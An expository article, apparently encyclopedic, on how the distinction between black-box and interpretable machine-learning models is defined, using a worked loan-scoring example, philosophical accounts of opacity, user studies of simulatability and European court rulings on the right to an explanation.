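# Black-box and interpretable models: how the formal distinction is drawn

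## Predictive models, their parameters and two meanings of "black box"

In machine learning, a predictive model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the facts on a loan application, into a prediction, such as whether the applicant will repay. The function contains numbers called parameters. People commonly call a model interpretable if a person can follow how those numbers turn the input into the prediction, and a black box if nobody can. Banks, hospitals and courts use both kinds. The difference has some legal weight in the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people some right to an account of the logic behind automated decisions about them. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues note in *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) that legal scholars disagree about how far that right reaches.

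Nobody has turned the informal distinction into a definition that the field accepts. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, quote the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's complaint that "interpretability" has "no agreed upon meaning" even though papers use it as if it were a mathematical term. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that a single definition is possible, because what helps a reader in one domain is useless in another. Existing partial definitions variously require that a person can carry out the whole calculation, that every parameter has a meaning, that the parameters trace back to the training data, that the model keeps to a restricted form, that answers to questions about it are easy to compute, or that it matches the way its user already reasons.

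### Parameters, training, mapping and form

A model is usually written as f(x; θ), where x is the input, θ (theta) stands for all the parameters, and f is the rule that combines the two. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, likewise define a model as a fixed function that produces a prediction from an input given its parameters. They apply this definition to both neural networks and Newton's law of gravity, in which the gravitational constant is a parameter that physicists determine by measurement. In their view, a machine-learned model differs from a classical one only in its size and its particular formula.

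Training is the procedure that sets the parameters. A lender might feed records of past loans to an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the predictions match what the borrowers did as closely as possible. The parameters then stay fixed. The term "black box" usually refers to the finished function, but the training procedure can also be hard to understand. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this difficulty learning opacity.

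Writers use the word "model" loosely. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, calls a single finished function a predictor and keeps "model" for a whole family of them, such as all linear functions of the inputs. Most writers call the single function the model. That function matters to an applicant because it, with its particular numbers, decides the case.

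A model's mapping is the relation between its inputs and outputs, and its form is the particular formula, tree or network that expresses this relation. For example, 2(x + 3) and 2x + 6 are two forms of one mapping because they give the same number for every x. A model's predictions depend only on its mapping, but its readability depends a good deal on its form.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction produced after training, often with a second, simpler model that imitates the first. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an unemployed 22-year-old without a car who asks for a loan of 10,000 and is refused by an automated system. The paper's method generates many similar applicants, records the system's decision for each, and fits a small decision tree to those decisions. The tree yields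 a rule, which is to refuse applicants aged 25 or under who have no job and ask for more than 5,000. It also yields changes that would reverse the decision, such as having a clerk's job and a car. The rule describes the small tree, and the original system may have reached its decision in a different way.

### A loan example

Suppose a lender considers only two facts about each applicant, yearly income in tens of thousands (x1) and the number of missed payments (x2). If a model gives a score, the lender approves applicants who score at least 0. The lender might use any of the three models below, whose numbers are invented.

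- Linear model: score = −1 + 0.5·x1 − x2.
- Decision tree: refuse if x2 ≥ 3; otherwise approve if x1 ≥ 3, and refuse if not.
- ReLU network: h1 = max(0, x1 − 2·x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − 1), score = h1 − 2·h2 − 0.5.

The linear model has three parameters: −1, 0.5 and the −1 that multiplies x2. The tree has two thresholds, both equal to 3. The network is a very small neural network, a model that passes its inputs through intermediate units before combining them. Each unit here computes a weighted sum of the inputs and then applies ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has nine parameters, two of which are zero and so don't appear in the formulas above: the weight on income in h2 and the added constant in h1.

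An applicant with an income of 70,000 and two missed payments has the inputs (7, 2). The linear score is −1 + 3.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the lender approves. The tree also leads to approval, because missed payments (2) are below 3 and income (7) is above 3. In the network, h1 = max(0, 7 − 4) = 3 and h2 = max(0, 2 − 1) = 1, so the score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as the linear model's, and the lender approves again.

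The three models agree on this input only by coincidence. If the applicant's income rises by 10,000, the linear score rises by 0.5 and the network's by 1. An applicant at (10, 3) scores 1 in the linear model and −0.5 in the network, and fails the tree's first test. The models are therefore three different mappings. But a tree that tested income first and missed payments second would approve and refuse exactly the same people as the original tree, so it would be the same mapping in a different form.

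All three are small enough to work through on paper. Commercial networks use the same sort of arithmetic on a much larger scale. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) puts current language models at hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters.

### The black box in engineering and in machine learning

The phrase "black box" is older than machine learning and originally described a way of working. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Black Box Method* traces it to the experiments an engineer would have to perform on sealed equipment to deduce what it does or how it could have been wired. In *A General Black Box Theory*, the philosopher and physicist Mario Bunge (1963) treats the idea mathematically. He represents every stimulus and response as a channel between the box and its surroundings and writes the response as a function of the input, with worked cases such as a box that amplifies and a box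 that damps. He calls his theory superficial because it leaves out the box's structure. He wanted to find out how much such an approach could do and where it failed.

In this sense anything can be a black box, even the linear loan score when its formula is available, if an observer looks only at inputs and outputs. Some machine learning researchers still use the term this way. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods, notes that people call neural networks black boxes because nobody completely understands their internal operations, but it uses the term for a model that one can query without seeing its architecture or weights.

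Systems engineers use "black box" in another way, to describe what went into the model. In *Artificial intelligence in bioanalytics*, a black-box model is one that relies only on relations learned from data, with no physical, chemical or biological principles written in, and a white-box model is fully mechanistic. By that standard, the linear loan score is a black box if its three numbers came from past loans alone, even though it is easy to compute by hand. This usage often causes misunderstandings between engineers and machine-learning researchers.

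Most definitions in the literature on explaining models instead join two conditions with an "or". In their survey, Guidotti and colleagues define a black box as a model whose internals are either unknown to the observer or "known but uninterpretable by humans". Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, describe the decision model as either incomprehensible to the people it affects or secret. Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary.

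A model is opaque by secrecy if someone withholds its workings from the observer. It is opaque by complexity if its workings are open to view but people still cannot understand them. Publishing a model's workings therefore removes only the first kind of opacity. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that regulators have a straightforward remedy for secrecy, but that when a system's volume overwhelms its reviewers, they resort to triage and delegation and leave some of it unreviewed.

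Some writers make finer distinctions. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports that the sociologist Jenna Burrell listed three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, scale and complexity, and technical illiteracy. The last is a useful addition, since a person who never learned algebra cannot understand even a published linear formula. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whose scheme appears in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), also distinguishes three kinds: secrecy, systems that take specialised skill to understand, and a "natural" opacity that he finds in some deep learning methods. A court can handle the second kind by calling an expert, but an expert is no help with the third. Both schemes raise the question of who fails to understand the system. Rudin's phrase "any human" leaves this question out, while the difference between Chesterman's last two kinds depends on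 it.

### Opaque, interpretable and comprehensible systems

Doran and colleagues come closest to a standard statement of the distinction. They examined how often words like "explain" appeared in conference papers on machine learning, language, vision and cognitive science between 2007 and 2016, and which words appeared near them. They found that researchers sometimes meant the mechanism of a system and sometimes the reasons behind a particular output. They proposed three kinds of system to clarify the difference.

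An opaque system is one in which the user cannot see the mechanisms that connect inputs to outputs. Doran and colleagues include two kinds of system in this class. The first is closed-source software, which is kept secret because its licensor does not want to reveal how it works. The second is the "genuine" black box, which is so complex that even inspecting the algorithm gives no insight into how the system gets from input to output.

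An interpretable system has visible mechanisms, and its user can "study and understand how inputs are mathematically mapped to outputs". Such a system needs a transparent model and a user with some technical knowledge. Their examples are regression models, in which a user can compare the weights on different inputs, and linear classifiers, in which a user can see which side of a boundary a case falls on. They consider deep neural networks unlikely to be interpretable by most users, because these networks may construct their own features and transform them non-linearly.

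A comprehensible system outputs symbols, usually words or pictures, along with its prediction. These let the user relate properties of the input to the output. Comprehensibility comes in degrees because users must make this connection themselves, using their own background knowledge. It also does not require transparency. If the lender's secret software printed "two missed payments" beside each refusal, it would be comprehensible to some degree but still completely opaque. Doran and colleagues compare a comprehensible system to a doctor who gives a patient the main indicators from the tests, and an interpretable system to the same doctor taking a colleague through the technical steps from results to diagnosis.

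Every model in the loan example maps inputs to outputs mathematically, including the network, and so does a network with a trillion parameters. The phrase about inputs "mathematically mapped to outputs" therefore can't separate interpretable models from black boxes, although people quote it because it sounds like a formal criterion. The distinction depends entirely on the words "study and understand", which the paper leaves undefined.

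The same goes for definitions based on tracing. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) describes interpretability as the ability to "clearly understand and trace how a model reaches its predictions". *A Survey of Explainable Knowledge Tracing* (2024), on models that estimate what a student knows, finds that the parameters of logistic regression (a linear score turned into a probability) make its decisions "easily traceable". In drug research, *Machine-Learning-Driven Molecular Design and Structure–Property–Performance Relationships in Pharmaceutical Chemistry* faults black boxes for "weak mechanistic traceability". The wording is common in applied papers, but it seems to have no canonical source, and the papers usually don't explain what a trace is. Taken literally, a trace of the loan network for (7, 2) is the line of arithmetic above, and a computer can print such a trace for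 any network. That doesn't settle what a person could do with a printout of a trillion multiplications. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) sensibly adds a time limit, saying that a model looks opaque when its steps are too many to follow in a reasonable time. Lipton's term simulatability expresses the same idea more carefully. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, restate it as a person's ability to take in the entire model at once and calculate its output.

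### Four cases

Varying secrecy and complexity separately distinguishes the two meanings of "black box". A lender could use a simple model, the three-term loan score, or a complicated one, a large network trained for the same job. In either case, the lender could publish the parameters or keep them secret.

| | Parameters secret | Parameters published |
|---|---|---|
| Three-term score | opaque by secrecy | not a black box |
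| Large network | opaque by secrecy and by complexity | opaque by complexity |

The secret score is a black box only in the weak sense that its formula is undisclosed. Suppose the lender's website returns a score for any figures a visitor enters. Entering (0, 0) gives −1, (1, 0) gives −0.5, and (0, 1) gives −2. A visitor who knows that the formula is linear can recover it from these three scores: the constant is −1, income has weight 0.5 and each missed payment has weight −1. A website that returned only "approve" or "refuse" would reveal less. A visitor who tried enough figures could still find that the lowest approved income is 2 with no missed payments, 4 with one and 6 with two, and use that pattern to predict every decision.

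Rudin gives the real example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Experts designed it from surveys, without machine learning, and Rudin infers from its documentation that it would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. She therefore classifies it as a black box because it is proprietary, not because it is complicated. But COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and elsewhere in the same paper Rudin cites it as an example of an overly complicated model, in which a 1% rate of typing errors would put errors in more than half of all surveys. A sum of 130 terms has a simple form but takes many steps to calculate, and the phrase "too complicated for any human" does not specify whether complexity refers to the form or the number of steps.

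The published score also has real counterparts. Rudin presents one model that predicts arrest within three years of release by adding or subtracting one point for each of five facts about age and prior arrests. A total of −1 corresponds to a risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 to 95.3%. Another consists of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences, and its rates of true and false positives are similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. A defendant can check either model by hand. They would count as black boxes only in the engineer's sense, in which someone chooses not to look inside.

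An outsider's experiments are much less reliable with the secret network, as even the tiny loan network shows. The same three queries return −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. An outsider who assumed a linear formula would conclude that the score is x1 − 0.5 and that missed payments make no difference. For (7, 2), that formula gives 6.5, but the network gives 0.5. Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS itself. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the fitted model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Although the fitted model was a fair summary of the scores, it was poor evidence about the formula. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and so may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.

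The engineering sense of "black box" does not cover a network with published weights, which is the important case for deep learning. Anyone can download the parameters and repeat the calculation exactly. Yet *Brokerage in the Black Box* warns that even full access to the weights may not reveal why a particular output arose, and it attributes this to the mathematics of such systems as well as to secrecy. That claim is about large networks. If the nine parameters of the loan network were published, it would be about as readable as the linear score, so a model is not opaque by complexity just because it is a network. Size plays some part, and so, perhaps, does the lack of any obvious meaning for quantities like h1.

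### Access and understanding in definitions from 2026

Recent work mostly still does not separate the two meanings. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), describes a black box as a model with observable inputs and outputs whose mapping is "unknown or excessively complex", which joins the two meanings with an "or". The paper adds that opacity depends on the observer and distinguishes AI developers, domain experts and ordinary users, which addresses Burrell's point about technical literacy. *AI in Drug Discovery* moves from one meaning to the other within a few lines, saying first that users can read only the inputs and outputs, then that the training process is too complex for them to interpret.

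The two meanings get mixed because transparency has two requirements. Afroogh and colleagues define a transparent model as one whose logic is "fully visible and comprehensible", so a model can fail that test by being hidden, incomprehensible, or both. If "black box" just means "not transparent", the term covers three of the four cases in the table, and people who agree that a model is a black box may still disagree about whether publishing it would help.

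*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of large language models, comes closer to separating the ideas. It calls models with disclosed architecture and parameters transparent and those with closed weights "black-boxesque", so transparency is purely a matter of access. It defines interpretability separately, as the extent to which humans can directly understand a model's structure and parameters, and says that language models with rapidly growing parameter counts are not inherently interpretable. On these terms, a network with published weights is accurately described as transparent but uninterpretable. However, "transparent" here means something much weaker than it does for Afroogh and colleagues, or for Doran and colleagues before them.

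Gambhir and colleagues give the clearest definitions of the recent group but apply them inconsistently. They write that interpretability is primarily a feature of a model's form, so Newton's law would be exactly as interpretable if the gravitational constant had some other value. They liken interpretability to description length, roughly the length of the shortest program that computes the function. None of this depends on who has the formula. Yet they class common language models as neither interpretable nor explainable because the user has no access to them. By that standard, the lender's secret three-term score belongs with the proprietary language models, even though its form is about as interpretable as a model's can be.

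## Following the calculation from input to prediction

The simplest way to give "study and understand" an exact meaning is to say that a model is interpretable if a person can follow every step from its input to its prediction. All three loan models pass this test. Larger networks cause trouble, as a short argument brings out:

1. A model is interpretable if a person can follow every step from input to prediction.
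2. If a neural network's weights are public, every step is explicit arithmetic, and a person can follow arithmetic.
3. Therefore every neural network with public weights is interpretable.

Few people accept the conclusion, because it would treat an open-weight language model the same as the three-term loan score, and no model with public weights could be opaque by complexity. But each step is a multiplication, an addition or a simple function such as ReLU, so the second statement is hard to dispute and the fault must lie in the definition.

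There are three obvious ways to amend it: limit the time that following the steps may take, limit the size of the model, or require each step to mean something to the person following it. Limits on time and size are the easiest to test, because both can be checked by counting.

### Counting operations

Each weight in a neural network requires two operations: multiplying a number by the weight and adding the product to a running total. The loan network has six weights, so they require 12 operations. Its two ReLU steps and the final comparison of the score with 0 bring the total to 15. The linear score has two weights and one comparison, so it takes 5 operations. The tree takes 2 comparisons for the applicant at (7, 2) and 1 for anyone with three missed payments. At one operation a second, a person can finish any of these calculations within 15 seconds.

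The same rule gives a rough figure for a language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and uses each weight about once per token. A model with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, needs about 14 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would need about 440 years to produce one token and about 130,000 years to produce a 300-token answer. A thousand people dividing the work perfectly would still need more than five months per token.

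These figures leave out some smaller calculations, such as comparing the tokens of a prompt with one another, but including them would not change the conclusion. A time limit counts the loan network as interpretable and excludes the language model, which is what most people want from a definition. The limit has to apply to a person working without a computer. A graphics card performs 14 billion operations in a fraction of a second, so if the machine's time counted, nearly every model in use would qualify as interpretable.

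### Simulatability

The best-known version of the time limit comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton distinguishes three notions of transparency. Simulatability concerns the model as a whole, decomposability concerns the meaning of its parts, and algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure.

In the strictest sense, a model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once. Lipton also describes simulatability as a procedure in which the person uses the input and the parameters to work through, in "reasonable" time, every calculation that the prediction requires. This fits the common view that sparse linear models, in which training has set most of the weights to zero, are easier to interpret than dense ones.

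However, a model can be too large to contemplate at once even when each prediction is easy to work through. A decision tree that asks every applicant 20 yes-or-no questions, with a different next question after each answer, contains 1,048,575 questions in all. Anyone can follow a single applicant down the tree in under a minute, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and one on the computation needed for a single prediction. The choice between them makes little difference for a linear score or an ordinary neural network, because every prediction uses every weight, but it can change whether a tree counts as simulatable.

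On either measure, a model's type alone does not determine whether it is interpretable. A linear score with 130 factors, roughly as many as COMPAS uses, takes 261 operations, while the loan network takes 15. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a big enough example of any of them could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Many applied papers nevertheless call a model interpretable simply because it is a regression or a tree. If the term is meant as simulatability, these papers should include a count of operations.

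Lipton admits that the word "reasonable" is subjective but argues that human cognition is limited enough to confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. An impatient user might allow one minute, or 60 operations, while a very patient auditor might allow a month of eight-hour working days, or about 580,000. The 7-billion-parameter model requires more than 20,000 times as many operations as even the auditor would allow. The vagueness therefore doesn't matter for language models, but it does for models with a few hundred or a few thousand operations, which probably include a good many credit scores and medical risk scores.

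A size limit is also odd because it applies to a model's form and not to its mapping. Padding the three-term loan score with a million multiplications by 1 would make it fail any sensible limit, yet it would still approve and refuse exactly the same people. If only the shortest form of a mapping counted, calling a model "not simulatable" would require proof that no shorter form exists, and nobody has such a proof for a large network.

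Lipton also remarks that humans are not transparent in any of the three senses. A loan officer can give reasons for refusing a loan but cannot list the steps by which their brain reached the decision, so requiring a model to be simulatable holds it to a standard that the officer does not meet.

### Opacity in computer simulations

Philosophers of science met the same problem earlier, in computer simulations of things like the climate. The usual starting point is the work of Paul Humphreys. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) compares his two definitions. In 2004 Humphreys called the path from a simulation's initial state to its final state epistemically opaque because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of its steps. In 2009 he gave a general definition, under which a process is opaque to an agent at a given time exactly when the agent does not know every "epistemically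 relevant" element of it at that time. It is essentially opaque if the agent's nature makes such knowledge impossible.

The 2009 version makes opacity relative to a person and a moment. For example, the lender's secret linear score is opaque to a visitor who has just opened the website, but stops being opaque once the visitor recovers its three numbers. A 7-billion-parameter network would be essentially opaque to any human if its individual multiplications count as relevant elements.

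Humphreys also described opaque processes as too fast for humans to follow. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed is irrelevant. A computer adds two numbers faster than anyone can watch, but a person can check the sum afterwards from the code and the logs. Humphreys had imagined that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a human to examine each step. Creel replies that a long enough program would still have too many steps to examine in a human lifetime.

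Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, still includes timeliness in the definition: a process is opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps in time. Schliesser says that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps of current language models as they happen, and that engineers may not be able to do so afterwards either. Creel's objection applies to the first point but not the second. Schliesser also complains that language models have no equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which makes it hard to trace a failure back to its cause. But recording is easy for a model with public weights, because an engineer who keeps the input and the random numbers used can recompute the intermediate results. Making sense of those results is harder, since there are about 14 billion of them per token.

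Creel also argues, against both Lipton and Humphreys, that being able to follow the calculation from one input to its output is not enough to make a whole model transparent, because some paths may be much shorter than others. Suppose the lender refuses everyone with three or more missed payments and sends all other applicants to a network with 7 billion parameters. An applicant with three missed payments can follow the entire calculation, which is one comparison, but it would be strange to call the system transparent for that reason. Creel allows that Lipton may have meant every possible path, but since there can be infinitely many inputs, nobody can check the paths one by one. A person would need to know how the parts of the program fit together, and the model would then be transparent because of that knowledge, not because the person had stepped through the calculation.

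Creel proposes to replace the single idea of transparency with three, each of which can occur without the others:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

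For the linear loan score, functional transparency means knowing that the lender weighs income against missed payments. Structural transparency means understanding the program that does the weighing. A person could have both and still not know that a clerk had typed one applicant's income in thousands instead of tens of thousands, which is a failure of run transparency. Creel's own examples include cosmic rays that flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, an error that reading the algorithm would not reveal.

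Creel grants that a person who knows a neural network's weights could trace the response of every unit to a new image, at least in a smaller network, and so predict how the network will classify it. In that sense the person knows how the code works. But Creel concludes that the network still lacks functional transparency, because the trace would not show why the network classifies the image correctly or how much each unit contributed. If that is right, a limit on time or size cannot fully repair the definition, because a person could follow every step within the limit and the network would still lack functional transparency.

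Beisbart makes the same point with two arguments, the first of which concerns what counts as a step. Humphreys's definition depends on "relevant elements", and a computation can be divided into elements in many ways. If the elements are large, a scientist can know all of them, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are as small as single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant, so the simulation may still not be opaque. The argument applies to networks with little change. A language model's calculation can be counted as one step ("apply the network"), a few dozen steps (one for each layer of units), or 14 billion, so the claim that a person can follow every step is not definitely true or false until someone specifies the size of a step.

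In 2018, Durán and Formanek tried to repair Humphreys's definition of opacity by specifying what a person must be able to do with the steps. In their version, a process is opaque if nobody can check by hand that it is correct. They took the idea from a debate about the four-colour theorem, whose proof required a computer to verify more than 1,000 configurations. Their version deals with the problem of step size, since nobody can check a large network by hand, however its calculation is divided into steps.

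Beisbart answers with a thought experiment about Susan, a "super-scientist" who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. Susan may know that one variable exceeded 1 at a certain step, and know the values of all the variables one step earlier, without grasping that those earlier values are the reason. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of the numbers had been different. So she can pass the test of hand-checking and still not understand the result. Susan would need 440 years to work through one token of the 7-billion-parameter model, and she might have to start again to find out what the model would have produced if one word of the prompt had been different.

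Beisbart's own definition therefore leaves out the steps of the calculation. It says that an application of a method is opaque to the degree that average scientists who have set it up and run it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why its outcome arose. The main sign that they understand is that they can work out what outcome a changed set-up would produce, and what set-up would produce a different outcome.

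The loan models show the difference on a small scale. In the linear model, one more missed payment always lowers the score by 1 point, and 20,000 of extra income always offsets that. Anyone who has seen the formula can predict these changes without recalculating the score. In the loan network, for an applicant with an income of 70,000, going from no missed payments to one lowers the score by 2 points, but going from two to three lowers it by 4. A person can trace each prediction in 15 operations but must trace several to notice this pattern.

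One objection is that scientists can rerun the simulation with a changed input. Beisbart replies mainly that reruns are slow, since a climate model may need hours of computing for each simulated month. That reply is much weaker for language models, which respond to a changed prompt in seconds. Beisbart's other reply, that reruns tend to teach people rough tendencies rather than exact quantities, seems stronger. Beisbart leaves open whether a scientist together with a computer should count as the one who understands.

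### Experiments on people who simulate models

Researchers can test simulatability, which is an advantage over most definitions of interpretability. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people recruited online to each work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small ReLU network. The models had two, three or five inputs with meaningless names, so that participants could not use background knowledge. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet that told them what to multiply and add. They worked out each model's yes-or-no answer for one input, then saw a slightly changed input and had to give the model's new answer. They could still see their earlier arithmetic but had no worksheet for redoing it. The researchers analysed responses from the 930 people who passed a simple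 addition test and said they had really tried.

| Model | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Small neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing gives the right answer half the time on either question, so these scores overstate how many participants could do the calculations. If everyone who couldn't do the logistic regression guessed, only about 27% of participants could do it. Textbooks treat logistic regression as a standard example of an interpretable model, and the participants had step-by-step instructions.

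On the original input, people's scores with the regression and the network were too close for the experiment to show a difference. With a worksheet, following a small network is about as feasible as following a regression. On the changed input, people did better than chance with the regression but not detectably better than chance with the network. Beisbart's Susan illustrates this gap between carrying out a model's steps and reasoning about a variation.

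Slack and colleagues also tested whether the number of operations predicts how well people do. They counted operations by instrumenting the program that ran each model. In their example, a path through five levels of a tree takes 17 operations and a path through ten levels takes 32, because each level requires fetching a value, checking whether the tree ends there and making the comparison. By their rule, the loan tree takes 8 operations for the applicant at (7, 2), whereas counting only comparisons gives 2. Any limit on the number of operations therefore depends on the counting rule.

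People took longer when any of the models required more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. According to the abstract, accuracy also falls as operations rise, but the detailed results show this trend clearly only for trees. The regressions and networks covered narrow ranges of operations that didn't overlap, so the data cannot separate the effect of the number of operations from the effect of the model's type. In six earlier experiments by Lage and colleagues, with 900 people in all, more complex sets of if-then rules similarly slowed people down without a significant effect on accuracy. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. The evidence for that figure is thin, since only networks required that many, but it would have to be about 140 million times higher to include the language model.

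Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked what people gain from seeing inside a model. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its prediction. The researchers chose the models and apartments so that the predictions were the same in nearly every case, which means any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

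In the first experiment, 1,250 people each judged 12 apartments after a practice round. For each apartment, those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-input model with its coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions, as the researchers had expected. People who saw the eight-input model with its coefficients were the worst, behind even those who saw no coefficients. The researchers had not registered this last comparison in advance, so it deserves less weight, but the second experiment gave the same result. In principle anyone can work out an eight-term sum, which takes only 16 operations, but people who are looking at a screen of numbers and dragging a slider apparently don't do the calculation.

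Seeing the simple model's coefficients did not lead people to follow its predictions more closely, although doing so would have improved their estimates. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

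The finding recurred in the second experiment, in which 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to typical American levels. It did not recur in the third, in which 1,000 people had to write down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. It reappeared in the fourth, with 800 people, but the difference between the two presentations essentially disappeared when a message warned participants that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the coefficients overloaded people and drew their attention away from the apartment itself. The results fit that explanation, though the participants were laypeople working on a single task.

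An open calculation can still help people find errors. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by looking at the coefficients and noticing that the one for bathrooms was too large, which they point out would have been much harder with a black box. The visible formula therefore helped experts who were searching for a weakness, although it hindered laypeople who were pricing one apartment after another.

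In these apartment experiments, "simulating" a model meant predicting its output by any means, while Lipton's definition requires a person to carry out the calculation. A person may learn to predict a model without knowing anything about its steps. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used the predictive sense to test post-hoc explanations, with more than 2,100 responses from users. One method, LIME, fits a simple linear model around a single case. It improved people's predictions on a task with tabular data, for both given and altered inputs. A method based on prototypes improved predictions for altered inputs with both tabular and text data. Such improvements make a model more predictable to its users but do not shorten its calculation.

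### Whether the formula or the steps explain a decision

European courts have had to decide whether a person affected by a decision needs a complete account of the calculation. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. She asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the General Data Protection Regulation entitled her to. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. But the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

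An expert appointed by a Vienna court said the company should hand over the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. To let her check the answer, the company would also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. In effect, this was everything a person would need to simulate the model.

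The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice ruled that the regulation gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the decision came about. Merely communicating a complex formula or describing every step in detail does not satisfy that right, because neither is "a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used, even if the operations are complex. If it believes the information contains trade secrets, it must show them to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

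The Court thus rejected the idea that a full trace is automatically an explanation, at least for the person who receives it. Its reasons were length and intelligibility, so a lender that used the two-question loan tree could presumably still satisfy the law by stating both questions. For more complicated scoring, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. In the loan network, an applicant with an income of 50,000 and two missed payments scores −1.5 and is refused. The lender could tell this applicant that an income of 65,000, or one fewer missed payment, would have led to approval. That statement includes none of the network's 15 operations, and a lender could produce a similar one for a network of any size by rerunning it with different inputs, without anyone having to follow the calculation.

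German courts are deciding how much detail the right requires. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports on four judgments of 21 October 2026 about the credit bureau SCHUFA. The Federal Court of Justice held that where a score decided whether a bank or shop would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another. SCHUFA sorts its data into about six types, such as past payment defaults and length of credit history, so the court in effect requires an explanation in large steps. SCHUFA nevertheless won its appeals. The claimants must reword two requests that the court found too vague, and the four cases go back to Dresden for a new hearing, as ntv also reported in *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). The Dresden court must determine whether each score was decisive.

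## What it takes for a parameter to have a meaning

Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The definition sets no limit on time or size. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and each weight in a linear model might stand for the strength of the association between an input and the outcome.

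"Intuitive explanation" is about as vague as "study and understand". But when people say that a weight means something, they usually seem to rely on three more definite conditions:

- The input that the weight multiplies has a meaning of its own.
- The weight has the same effect on the prediction whatever the other inputs are.
- The weight is identifiable, so the mapping, or the training data, allows only one value for it.

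The linear loan score appears to satisfy all three conditions. Income and missed payments are ordinary facts about a person. Each missed payment lowers the score by 1 point at any income. No other three numbers in the same formula would produce the same scores.

### Inputs with a meaning of their own

Lipton points out that decomposability disqualifies some models with anonymous or highly engineered inputs. Suppose the lender buys a column of data labelled only "factor 17" and the trained model gives it a weight of 0.8. The model is still linear and easy to calculate by hand, but nobody can tell an applicant what the 0.8 means.

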